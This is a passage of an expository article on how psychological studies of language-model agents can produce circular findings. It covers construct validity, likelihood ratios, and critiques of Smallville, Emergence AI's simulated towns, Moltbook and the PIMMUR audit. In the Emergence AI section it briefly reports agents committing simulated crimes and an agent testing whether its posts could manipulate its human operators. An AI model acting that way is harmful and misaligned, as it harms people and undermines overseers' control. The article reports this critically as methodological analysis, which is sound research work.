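# Circular findings in psychological studies of AI agents: telling built-in behaviour from discovered behaviour

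## How a psychological label can produce its own evidence

Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science now run experiments on artificial agents that use large language models to decide what to do. They give an agent a personality, a mood or a bias, usually by writing a few words into its instructions, and then report how it behaves when it answers a questionnaire, plays an economic game or acts in a simulated town. Some of the results are evidence of how the agent works, but others show only that a program with the word "anxious" in its instructions produced anxious-sounding text. A circular finding is a result that one would expect from the words or rules the researchers put in, whether or not the agent has the psychological attribute they name.

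### The agent and its scaffold

A language model is a neural network that continues a given text one token at a time, basing each token on all the tokens before it. A token can be anything from a single character to a whole word. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) explains that a chatbot usually first learns to predict the next token across billions of words. Developers then tune it on pairs of instructions and responses, and on human rankings of its answers. The model learns a lot from the early training about how people write about anxious, agreeable or prejudiced characters, and the later tuning makes it likely to follow instructions.

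On its own, the model does nothing between requests. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, which is everything around the model that lets it act over time: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every exchange), a memory, state variables, tools, rules and a schedule. For example, an invented agent called Nora might work in a simulated office. Its system prompt contains a persona prompt, which describes the character the model plays and often includes personality traits: "You are Nora, an anxious accountant of 34." A memory file stores yesterday's events. A variable called "stress" holds a number from 0 to 10, and ordinary code sends the agent home when the number passes 8. The agent also has a tool for messaging colleagues, and a clock triggers a new decision every simulated hour. Fifty such agents in one office make a generative agent-based model, a simulation of many interacting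 agents in which a language model makes the decisions that fixed rules made in older simulations.

Suppose an agent called Nora leaves early every Friday. If the code makes her leave when her "stress" score passes 8, and the score passes 8 on Fridays, then leaving early is built-in behaviour, meaning that the scaffold contains an instruction for it, mentions it or computes it directly. If the scaffold does none of these and the habit arises from the model, the setting or the messages between agents, it is emergent behaviour. But the habit may also come from the model's training text, which could contain so many stories about office workers leaving early on Fridays that any office agent would do the same. A researcher has to check for such learned patterns separately, because inspecting the scaffold won't reveal them.

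There is nothing wrong with building a trait into an AI agent. A hospital that wants an irritable simulated patient for training nurses should write "irritable" into the prompt, and the prompt has worked if the patient snaps at people. The mistake is to present the snapping as a discovery about irritability.

### What a score means and what a manipulation stands for

Anxiety and agreeableness are constructs, attributes that psychologists infer from behaviour or answers because nobody can observe them directly. To study a construct, a researcher needs an operationalization, a concrete procedure that stands in for it. For example, a researcher might ask ten questions about worrying to measure anxiety, or announce that an exam starts in five minutes to induce it. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score or the manipulation as being about the construct the researcher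 names.

Psychologists have worked on the measuring side and the causing side in largely separate literatures, which Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, an article for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, joins for research on language models. On the measuring side Lin starts from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and from Samuel Messick's synthesis of 1989. In that tradition validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, and never to a questionnaire as such. The interpretation is an argument, and five sorts of evidence bear on it:

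- whether the items cover the construct
- whether respondents arrive at their answers in the way the interpretation supposes
- whether the answers hang together as the theory predicts
- whether scores relate to other variables as they should
- what follows from using the scores

A questionnaire that works on people carries no warranty for a language model. With a new respondent, researchers must make the argument again.

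According to Lin, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Good statistical results alone cannot show that a measure meets these conditions. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes experience of time, a persisting self and a body that threats can harm. Nobody has established that current models have these.

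One could object that only a human could meet this standard. Lin addresses this by redefining constructs as "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in theory without assuming human mechanisms. For anxiety, the suggested signs are more markers of uncertainty, more negative language and more hesitant responses. This redefinition makes it easier to say what it would mean for a construct to exist in a model. But it does little to prevent circularity, because one would expect the same signs from a model instructed to "be anxious".

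Much research on people cannot meet the Borsboom demand. Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, argues that rating scales yield numbers with practical and predictive uses, but that psychologists have never tied those numbers to a property in the way a weighing scale ties its reading to the weight of apples. Uher also argues that many psychologists mistake the description in a questionnaire item for the thing it describes. If that is right, the problem is older than language models, but it is harder to ignore with them because they learned mostly from descriptions.

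Lin traces the standards for judging claims about cause and effect to Donald Campbell, Julian Stanley and Thomas Cook. A study supports such a claim if the manipulation produced the change, rather than something that varied along with it, if the effect holds elsewhere, if the statistics support the conclusion, and if the manipulation represents the cause named in the theory. Psychological labels run into difficulty with the last requirement. Lin's example is a prompt of the form "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" In people, pressure to conform involves protecting one's status and avoiding exclusion. The prompt may well shift a model's answer, but perhaps only because sentences about universal agreement tend to precede more agreement in the training text. In that case, the prompt changes the output without exerting social pressure.

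Words can also imply more than the researcher intended. In an experiment by Gui and Toubia that Lin describes, a model was given a product price of $8 instead of $5. It inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and simulated demand at first rose with price, which is not how shoppers behave. When Gui and Toubia explained the intervention in the prompt, the demand curves became plausible again, though Lin notes that this disclosure may change the process being simulated. If a price alone can prompt unintended inferences, a word like "anxious" surely can too.

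Lin joins the traditions because a single output from a model often serves as both the measurement and the outcome of the experiment. When a psychologist frightens a student with an exam and then gives her a questionnaire, the exam is an event and the questionnaire is text. With an agent, the fright is usually text as well, and the same network processes both. If the prompt specifies too little, the model may do something irrelevant, such as calculating expected values when the researcher wanted to observe its aversion to risk, but Lin warns that with too much specification the study measures instruction-following instead of a disposition. The result can be what Lin calls a "measurement phantom", a statistical regularity in the output that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon. Lin asks for more evidence the more ambitious the claim.

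### Circularity as a ratio

Consider two explanations of an agent's behaviour. Perhaps a construct-like process is at work: something in the agent plays the part that anxiety plays in a theory of anxiety, affects many different tasks, and would alter the behaviour if it altered. Or perhaps the model merely follows the words. What matters is how much more probable the result is under one explanation than under the other, and statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

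likelihood ratio = P(result, if a construct-like process is at work) ÷ P(result, if the model merely follows the words)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if a construct-like process is present, divided by its probability if only the words influence the behaviour. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of such a process by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A finding is circular when the ratio is close to 1 and the words alone make the result probable. Both conditions are necessary, because the ratio can also be close to 1 when neither explanation predicts the result, which makes the result puzzling rather than circular.

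Suppose a persona prompt reads "You are anxious and worry about what might go wrong", and the agent then agrees with the questionnaire item "I often worry about what might go wrong". The chance of agreement might be 0.98 if an anxiety-like process is operating in the agent and 0.95 if it is only following the prompt's wording, a ratio of 1.03. Someone who gave the anxiety-like process a 20 per cent chance before the test should give it about 20.5 per cent afterwards.

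The same prompt can be used with a different test. The agent copies out several hundred lines of a warehouse inventory, a job not mentioned in the prompt. A few lines describe dangers, such as a gas leak, and a few describe equally vivid but harmless things, such as a brass band. Suppose the agent's copying errors cluster just after the dangers but not after the harmless items. If some process gives threats priority over the task, this result is fairly likely, say 0.6. If the model merely follows the prompt's wording, we would expect it to make worried remarks but copy as accurately as ever, so the result is less likely, say 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the probability of such a process from 20 to 60 per cent.

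These numbers are invented, and in a real dispute most of the argument would be over the lower one. If the model has learned from novels and textbooks that anxious people make slips after a fright, and it acts out the whole stereotype, then word-following also predicts the copying errors. If the probability of those errors under word-following is 0.5, the ratio drops to 1.2, which raises the 20 per cent only to 23. The same errors can therefore be informative or nearly worthless, depending on how much of the stereotype the word "anxious" evokes in that particular model, which has to be tested by experiment. A defender of the anxious agent might reply that a sufficiently thorough performance, one that spreads to every task and depends on a single internal state, is itself a construct-like process. Lin's idea of a computational analog gives that reply some support. But the reply needs evidence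 about the internal state and the spread, and agreement with a questionnaire item provides neither.

### Five routes to a circular finding

A study can end up with a ratio near 1 in at least five ways:

1. The researcher requests the behaviour in the prompt.
2. The text that induces the trait and the test that measures it share wording.
3. A variable with a psychological name drives the behaviour through a coded rule.
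4. The model recognises the study and produces the result that goes with it.
5. The same model, or the same scoring rubric, both creates the trait and grades it.

A prompt can explicitly request the behaviour being studied, for example by ordering agents to show confirmation bias. Shared wording between a prompt and a test is often harder to notice, because the two can draw on the same source without repeating a sentence. If a researcher writes a persona prompt using adjectives from a personality inventory and then gives the agent that inventory, the researcher has already supplied the answers.

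Recognition means that the model identifies which experiment or theory the researcher is testing. It differs from contamination, which is the presence of a test, an experiment or its known results in the training data. Lin gives the example of the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire whose items can appear word for word in text collected from the web, so a model's answers may reflect memorized associations. Contamination makes recognition possible but doesn't prove that it happened on a given occasion. A model could also work out the purpose of a new experiment from its design.

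The circularity is easiest to see when a rubric grades an agent on the same description used to create it. Suppose a model writes dialogue for an "agreeable" agent from the description "warm, cooperative, trusting", and then scores the dialogue for warmth, cooperation and trust. A high score shows that the model used the description consistently, but the test included no independent evidence that could have contradicted the description.

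### McDermott on hopeful names

The coded-rule route was already a problem in 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his own field in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He objected to "wishful mnemonics", names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" that programmers gave to parts of their programs. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone would still believe that it implements some part of understanding.

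*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, includes another of McDermott's examples. Some programs stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two symbols, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott proposed that the programmer swap in a meaningless symbol and "see if he still admires his system". If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive.

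Nora's "stress" variable has the same problem. If we rename it G1073, the finding "stressed agents leave work early" becomes "agents whose G1073 exceeds 8 leave work early", which is a line of the source code. McDermott put the burden of proof on the person who chose the name, without claiming that such a program could never understand anything. A researcher could still meet that burden, for instance by showing that the variable predicts behaviour that no rule connects to it.

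Mitchell extends the warning from programs to tests. Researchers had named a set of language tasks the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when machines outscored people on it, headline writers announced that a model had outperformed humans in understanding language. The tasks covered only a narrow part of general language understanding, and some of them allowed statistical shortcuts. Researchers can thus give a hopeful name to the outcome as easily as to the cause, and a study that gives an "anxiety scale" to an "anxious" agent uses such names for both.

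In the programs McDermott discussed in 1976, replacing an English name throughout would have changed the reader's impression but not how the program ran. A language model's output, by contrast, depends on the names it receives. If the scaffold inserts the line "stress: 9" into the prompt, the word "stress" is part of the input, and "G1073: 9" may well lead to different behaviour. Researchers can therefore run McDermott's thought experiment as a real one by adding a label control, a condition in which they remove, replace or reverse the psychological word and hold everything else fixed. Where the variable acts only through code and its name never reaches the model, McDermott's original point still applies.

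### Smedslund on what the words already settle

The psychologist Jan Smedslund made a related complaint about research on people. In *What is psychologic?*, Smedslund (1990) used the term "pseudo-empirical" for studies that apply empirical methods to logically necessary relationships. Smedslund (2015) gives an example in *Why Psychology Cannot be an Empirical Science*. A researcher collects data to test whether surprised people have experienced something unexpected, and finds that they have. But people cannot be surprised unless something unexpected has happened, so no observation could have counted against the hypothesis. If the data had seemed to contradict it, the researcher would have concluded that the person was not really surprised, that something unexpected had happened after all, or that the method was at fault. Smedslund suggests checking for this problem by negating the hypothesis.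 If the negation is absurd, data cannot test the hypothesis.

He allows that the line between what is true by meaning and what is true by fact may be gradual, and that a negation can be more or less absurd. Ordinary language implies that the more unexpected an event is, the more it surprises people, but it never gives the exact curve. Data can also show whether the assumptions behind an inference hold, for example whether the person is pretending. His larger conclusion, that psychology cannot be an empirical science in the classical sense, depends on further arguments about the irreversibility of experience and the endless variety of contexts. One can reject that conclusion and still accept the point about surprise.

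In *Is psychological science progressing?*, Smedslund, Arnulf and Smedslund (2022) examined how common this problem is, using 50 studies from a pool of 1,565 psychology articles. They set aside the participants' answers and used an algorithm to estimate how far the questionnaire items overlapped in meaning. From those estimates alone, they looked for clusters of items, as psychologists normally do with people's answers. In 47 of the 50 studies, items belonged significantly more strongly with their own construct than with the others. In one pair of items from the data, a person who says she plans to eat fish for dinner will probably also say she expects to, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing.

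This is weaker than it may sound. The team told the procedure how many clusters to find, asked only whether at least one suitable structure existed, and did not try to reproduce each study's statistics. Taken one at a time, 131 of the 205 constructs (64 per cent) stood out significantly. The exercise does show that wording can account for much of a pattern that looks like a finding about people. A language model learned from text which words go together, so it should be at least as prone to reproduce such a pattern. Smedslund and colleagues suggest treating what the wording predicts as the prior expectation and using the word "discovery" only for significant departures from it. This is similar to the likelihood ratio, where a result counts as evidence only to the extent that the words do not already predict it.

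An agent study is nevertheless not pseudo-empirical in Smedslund's sense. His check is whether a claim's negation is absurd, and it is not absurd to deny that "an agent with 'agreeable' in its prompt behaves agreeably". Models can fail to follow instructions, follow them for a while and then drift, or follow them in a sense nobody intended. A word in a prompt affects a model's behaviour causally, whereas being surprised is linked to meeting the unexpected by meaning. Even a dull result of this sort is therefore an empirical fact about the model, and it becomes circular only when someone offers it as evidence about agreeableness.

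An experiment by Zakazov and colleagues, which Lin reports, shows that a confident guess about a label can be very wrong. They put language models through a simulated version of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give a "learner" what seem to be electric shocks. Models with a highly agreeable persona disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt, though one might expect an agreeable participant to go along with the experimenter. Many of the highly agreeable models quit before the learner showed any distress, at a point where the least agreeable models were still obeying. The label "agreeable" may have worked as "kind" rather than "compliant", or the models may have recognised a very famous experiment and the moral that people usually draw from it. The result doesn't rule out either explanation, and neither requires the models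 to have a trait.

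## Stating the claim and listing what was put in

A researcher could draw several conclusions from the highly agreeable models that quit early in the simulated Milgram study: that the word "agreeable" makes those models disobey sooner, that agreeable people would disobey sooner, or that the agents are realistic enough for a classroom exercise. These conclusions can all use the same transcripts, but they need very different further evidence. The first step in designing or judging a study is therefore to write its claim as one sentence, such as "In this setting, agents with this prompt did X more often than agents without it, which tells us about Y." Y, the target of the claim, is the easiest part to leave vague.

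### Naming the target

Lin distinguishes four levels of claim, and the output "I am anxious" could be used at any of them. In tool use, the claim is about something outside the model. A researcher might have the model summarise diary entries, with "I am anxious" as its summary of what a patient wrote. She has to show that the summaries are accurate and that they don't change when she rewords the prompt. In behavioural characterization, the claim is about the model itself, for example that it reports anxiety under certain conditions. Before calling the output anxiety, she needs evidence that it measures something like anxiety and isn't just an accident of format.

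Human simulation studies claim that the model answers as people in a specified population would. This claim requires human data and a match that holds across changes to the prompt, the task and the comparison group. Cognitive modelling is the most ambitious level because it claims that processes inside the model reveal something about how human anxiety works, which similar answers alone cannot establish. A researcher who moves up from characterization to simulation or modelling must meet the earlier requirements as well as the new ones.

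*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulations with many interacting agents, sorts studies by aim in a similar way. Researchers may test whether a social behaviour arises spontaneously in language models, which would make it a property of the AI. They may use agents as proxies for people, to test whether a factor leads people to a certain behaviour. They may engineer a group of agents to show a behaviour, in which case it doesn't matter whether the behaviour is spontaneous. Or they may just describe what a society of AI agents does.

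The audit illustrates the difference with the public goods game. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and decide how many to put in a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 20 coins. But each coin returns only half a coin to the player who put it in, so a player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute all of theirs ends up with 25. Economists call this free-riding. Now suppose a researcher gives most of the agents the persona prompt "You are selfish and care only about your own earnings."

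| Aim | Example of a claim | Effect of the selfish persona |
|---|---|---|
| Find a property of the AI | Language-model agents free-ride of their own accord. | Fatal, because the prompt told them to. |
| Use agents as proxies for people | Groups of selfish people stop contributing within ten rounds. | Acceptable as a description of the population, but the claim still needs data from selfish people. |
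| Engineer a behaviour | These agents free-ride reliably enough to test a new rule on them. | Harmless, because free-riding is the specification. |
| Describe an AI society | Agents with this prompt contributed two coins per round on average. | Harmless as long as "with this prompt" stays in the claim. |

The claims in the table are invented, but the audit makes the same distinction. Its standards allow selfish personas in a study of how selfish individuals play the game, but not in a general study of how agents play it. The audit applies the same reasoning to anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. A researcher studying anchoring has to show the agents a number, but if she also tells them to pay attention to it, she starts to produce the effect herself.

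Even with a legitimate persona, not every result is a finding. In a study of selfish players, low contributions in the first round follow from the word "selfish". It is less obvious whether selfish agents would pay to punish each other, or would contribute more if they knew the game would continue. The researcher therefore has to check each reported outcome separately, which requires knowing everything that went into the agents.

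### The input list

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the code in the scaffold a "harness". It builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools and keeps track of the agent's state, in a loop that runs without a person guiding each step. A psychological word or rule can enter at any of these points, so a list that stops at the persona prompt will miss a lot. A fuller list includes:

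- the persona, including relationships with other agents
- goals, and the message that starts each new turn
- events and memories that the researchers planted before the start
- instructions on what to remember and how to reflect on it
- state variables, and any code that reads them
- the names of the available actions
- rules for surviving, earning points or winning
- the instructions or definitions that the graders used
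- anything that people could type in during the run

The researcher then writes the reported outcomes next to the list and marks how each input relates to them. An outcome is requested if an input instructs the agent to produce it, named if an input mentions it without such an instruction, and computed if code produces it regardless of what the model writes. For Nora, the anxious accountant, the early departures are computed, and the worry in her messages is named in the persona. If her colleagues start to route difficult clients away from her, and nothing in the scaffold mentions this, the outcome gets no mark.

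An outcome without a mark is only a candidate for emergent behaviour, since it may still be a pattern learned in training. "Named" is the hardest mark to interpret, because a single mention may have no effect or may account for the whole result. Only an experiment that changes the word can show which.

### A seeded party in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town that researchers still compare newer agent societies with. Twenty-five agents, all running on the ChatGPT model of the time, lived in "Smallville" for two simulated days. Before the simulation started, the team gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at a café, and made another, Sam, a candidate for mayor. They also wrote into Maria's description that she had a crush on Klaus.

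By the end, the number of agents who knew about the party had risen from 1 to 13, and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy from 1 to 8. The researchers searched the agents' memories for the conversation in which each one had heard the news, to check that none had made it up. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, about 50 knew each other at the start and about 222 at the end. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party at the right time, including Maria and Klaus, whom she had invited.

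Park and colleagues call these social behaviours emergent rather than pre-programmed, but they were partly built into the inputs. Isabella was given the intention of holding a party, which normally involves inviting people. Nobody told Maria to ask Klaus out, but she was given a crush on him, which is close to an instruction to do so. The inputs also made talk about the election more likely, because John, the pharmacist, was described as liking to discuss local politics with his friend Tom.

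The memory system also made a romance more likely than a chore to come back into an agent's prompt, other things being equal. Agents retrieved memories according to a score that added together each memory's recency, relevance and importance. The model rated importance from 1 to 10, and the prompt gave a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model rated asking a crush out on a date at 8 and cleaning a room at 2.

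The researchers did not instruct the guests to remember the party, plan for it or turn up. Seven of the twelve stayed away. Three said they had other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. Scripted guests would not have failed to come in this way, so attendance is the best candidate for emergent behaviour in the study. But the researchers noticed that the model's tuning seemed to make the agents unusually polite and cooperative. Isabella rarely rejected a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading unrelated to her interests. Perhaps guests came because the model tends to make characters agree to things. With one reported run and one model, the study can't show how much of the attendance came from that tendency.

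Researchers can investigate where a behaviour comes from with an ablation, removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. Park and colleagues ablated memory, planning and reflection, but they measured believability. They took agents from the end of the full simulation, interviewed them with some components switched off, and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. On the resulting scale, agents with all the components scored 29.9, those without reflection 26.9, and those with neither reflection nor planning 25.6. Agents with no access to their memories scored 21.2, slightly below answers crowdworkers wrote in character.

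The researchers did not re-run the town without each component, because the simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare. The ablation therefore shows that reflection improved the interview answers, but it provides no evidence that the party would have failed without it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding that rumours and relationships arose mainly from memory and reflection rather than from the initial prompts, but the ablation did not compare those two sources.

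Most of the planted inputs do no harm to the project's main purpose, which was to create believable characters for games, rehearsal spaces and prototypes. If a game designer can plant one intention and the characters then hold a party, the tool works. The inputs matter when someone uses Smallville as evidence of how social life arises.

### Crime in Emergence AI's towns

In 2026 the company Emergence AI ran simulated towns for about two weeks. Its own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, describes five parallel worlds with ten agents each. The worlds had identical roles, starting conditions, rules and tools, and differed only in which models they used.

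| Model | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The world ended after about 4 days |
| Mixture of models | 352 | Seven died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising after 15 days |

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) presented the experiment to *Fortune* readers as a ranking of the models.

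The agents could commit these crimes because Emergence AI had given them the means. Their tools for social interaction included "punch", "intimidate" and "commit arson", alongside "hug", "kiss" and "wave". The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Several crimes were therefore both available as actions and forbidden by the rules, but the scaffold did not instruct agents to commit them. The agents also had a motive, because their energy ran down over time and they had to earn more in a world of scarce resources or die. Code computed the deaths. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI agents turn to crime of their own accord, since the designers had put in the scarcity, the forbidden actions and the prohibitions.

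The differences between the worlds are much more informative. Every world had the same tools and energy rule, so these alone can't explain why agents running on one model committed hundreds of crimes and agents running on another committed none. A suitable claim would be "In this scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash agents committed far more recorded crimes than Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents." This is behavioural characterization, and it couldn't be predicted from the input list.

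Even this narrower claim depends on how one counts crimes. Emergence AI recorded nearly four times as many crimes in the Gemini world as in the Grok world, but the Gemini world also lasted nearly four times as long, and both averaged roughly 46 crimes a day. The low count in the GPT-5-mini world may reflect restraint or mere inactivity, because the agents failed to keep themselves alive. Emergence AI took its figures from one representative run of each world. It notes that the numbers varied between runs but gives no range, and it doesn't define a crime. The grader's definition is also an input, and without it a reader cannot tell whether, for example, an unkind message counted as intimidation.

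The mixed world casts further doubt on the ranking of models. Agents running on Claude committed crimes there but none in the all-Claude world, so the absence of crime was not a fixed property of the model. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, but the Claude agents could also have been retaliating, or running out of energy because others had stolen from them. To separate these explanations, one could run a world in which Claude agents lose the same amount of energy without seeing anyone commit a crime.

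Emergence AI says it does not present its observations as causal claims about the models. But in the same account, it proposes that highly creative agents may be "structurally predisposed" to instability, which is such a claim. It also reports that an agent called Mira began to test whether billboard posts could manipulate the human operators, and that nobody had explicitly programmed such awareness. The roles in each world included a scientist, a behaviour analyst and a risk researcher. If Mira had one of those roles, an experiment on people would be much less surprising, so the anecdote should include her persona.

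### Who was writing on Moltbook

Researchers wrote the inputs for Smallville and for Emergence AI's towns and could list them, but thousands of strangers wrote the inputs for Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stores an agent's character in a file called SOUL.md and starts the agent on a schedule to read the forum and perhaps post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and discussed their own consciousness. Some commentators took this as a sign of emergent machine intelligence.

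Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of the activity came from people who intervened directly. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, has a coefficient of variation of 0.25. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and 29.9 per cent fell in between. Four accounts wrote about 32 per cent of all comments. Their comments on the same post were typically 12 seconds apart, and almost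 all of their comments were made on a single day.

Li also looked for the first posts on six viral themes, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The agent that founded Crustafarianism had an irregular posting pattern. The fashion for writing about "my human" came instead from the platform, which suggested in its instruction file that agents share something they had helped their human with. An agent could therefore have written about "my human" even if its owner had left it entirely alone.

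The timing method is less reliable than its percentages make it seem. The schedule only wakes an agent, which then decides whether to post, so an autonomous agent that often stays silent would look irregular too. Li found no association between the classification and either signs of promotion in the posts or features of the owners' accounts. The method's main support is therefore a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents, but Li gives two conflicting accounts of what happened next. In one, human-influenced agents came back first, and in the other, agents on a schedule resumed before people had returned.

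The result also depends on the sample. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same cut-off of 1.0 to a different set of agents from Moltbook's first week and flagged only 20.1 per cent of them. At least half of those agents had posted no more than twice, so there were hardly any gaps between posts to measure. Li recounts that the news site 404 Media found a security hole that let people post directly as any agent, so a screenshot from that period is poor evidence that an agent wrote the post. This may be more useful to know than either percentage.

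An owner decides much of an agent's behaviour in advance, even when nobody intervenes later. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens Moltbook agents to programmable personas because files written by people specify their beliefs, traits and posting rules. Some owners probably leave more latitude than others. Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of such files by placing 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. Four ran on the same model but had different SOUL.md files. The file for "Oracle" prohibited questions and recommended one precise sentence over a paragraph. Oracle asked no questions and averaged 9.3 words per post or comment, while an agent with the default file averaged 92. "Contrarian", whose file praised disagreement, used phrases such as "I disagree" and "however" at three times the default agent's rate.

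The files already contained instructions for these outcomes, almost word for word. The message that started each session, which the agents received about 400 times, also included an instruction to engage according to their SOUL.md personality. Wilson and colleagues present the study as research on how configuration predicts "emergent social behavior", but Oracle's brevity is built-in behaviour. They nearly acknowledge this when they explain that personality files had the widest effects because those files directly encode the desired style.

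However, a match between a file and a behaviour doesn't prove that the file caused the behaviour. In the same study, an agent on GPT 5.4 also asked no questions, although it had the default file, which doesn't prohibit them. If Wilson and colleagues had tested Oracle's file only on GPT 5.4, they might have credited the file with something the model did anyway. They avoided this mistake by comparing Oracle with a default agent that ran on Oracle's model and did ask questions.

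Owners may also influence agents in ways they never wrote down. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on Twitter/X, using 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. On 37 of them, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that did too. The correlations were weak, with a median of about 0.07 across all 43 features. The pattern also appeared among agents with no public profile text, and Luo and colleagues infer that agents pick up some of their owners' habits through everyday use. But an agent with an empty public profile may still have detailed instructions in its SOUL.md file, which is private.

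A persona file does not determine everything an agent does. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over one month, found that they matched their declared personas only weakly and moved further from them as they interacted. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents barely adapted to one another or to feedback, and suggest that the underlying model or the initial prompt determines how they behave. They assume that no people take part in the conversations, which the security hole makes doubtful. A file may well control the length of an agent's posts on the first day but not what it discusses a month later.

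Outsiders can't complete the input list for the claim that AI agents founded a religion by themselves, because they can't read the founder's SOUL.md file or know what its owner typed. Claims that only describe the forum are less affected by this gap. For example, Li reports that 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. This is true of Moltbook whoever wrote the comments, but we can learn little from it about what agents do when people leave them alone.

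### How often instructions steer the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* estimates how common built-in results are. Its September 2026 version checks 576 studies from 350 papers, published between December 2022 and May 2026, against six principles whose initials spell PIMMUR.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role. | 85.4% |
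| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to a summary from the researcher. | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time. | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not push agents towards the expected result. | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model cannot work out which experiment it is in. | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with data on real people, not only with a theoretical model. | 36.1% |

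Of the studies, 91.1 per cent failed at least one principle, and only 14 (2.4 per cent) met all six. The rest had no recorded failure but lacked some of the information needed to judge them on all six.

The 91.1 per cent figure doesn't mean that nine in ten studies are circular. A study that compares its agents only with a mathematical model fails Realism and may tell us little about people, but nobody has written its result into a prompt. The auditors also state that their principles don't apply to research that studies groups of machines for their own sake. But their inclusion criteria required only an explicit objective or target phenomenon, whether or not it concerned human society, so some studies may have failed a standard that was irrelevant to their claim.

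Minimal-Control is the principle closest to the input list. The auditors distinguish instructions that a simulation needs in order to run from instructions that steer it. In a study of rumours, agents need to be able to interact with their neighbours, but they don't need an instruction to act sceptically. An instruction violates the principle if the simulation could run without it but the reported phenomenon would plausibly disappear. Six language models read each study's prompts and stated goal, and judged whether anything in the prompts could steer the agents towards the behaviour in question. On average, they flagged 50.6 per cent of the instructions.

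The judges disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 flagged 72 per cent and Gemini 3.7 only 27 per cent. To see how well the models matched human judgement, the auditors compared them with human verdicts on 33 simulations from 20 papers. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Kappas for the six models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, with a mean of 0.49. If the human judges and a model each flagged half of the simulations, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they disagreed on about one in four. With so much disagreement, 50.6 per cent is a rough estimate, and a flag on a particular study is a reason to read its prompts but does not settle the question.

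The models also biased the estimate upward by often flagging prompts that assigned personality traits, which human experts accepted as a way to give agents the variety of a real population. But many papers don't publish all their prompts, and the missing ones may include steering instructions, so the auditors regard their compliance rates as upper bounds. The audit doesn't show which problem is larger.

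Whether a personality prompt steers the result depends on the claim. "You are highly agreeable" adds useful variety to a study of how rumours travel through a mixed population, but it supplies much of the answer in a study of whether agents cooperate spontaneously. The auditors judged such cases from the text of the prompts. They concede that deleting an instruction and checking whether the simulation still runs would be more accurate, but this was not feasible for 576 studies. A researcher with a single study can delete each questionable line on her input list in turn and rerun the simulation.

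## Checking that a human questionnaire measures anything in a model

The input list covers what researchers put into an agent, but they often judge its output with a questionnaire written for people. A score labelled "extraversion" may not measure extraversion in a language model, even when nobody has written a trait into the prompt. It is best to test the questionnaire on the model without a trait prompt first, because a trait prompt is another source of orderly answers and makes the scale harder to judge.

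### How a model takes a personality test

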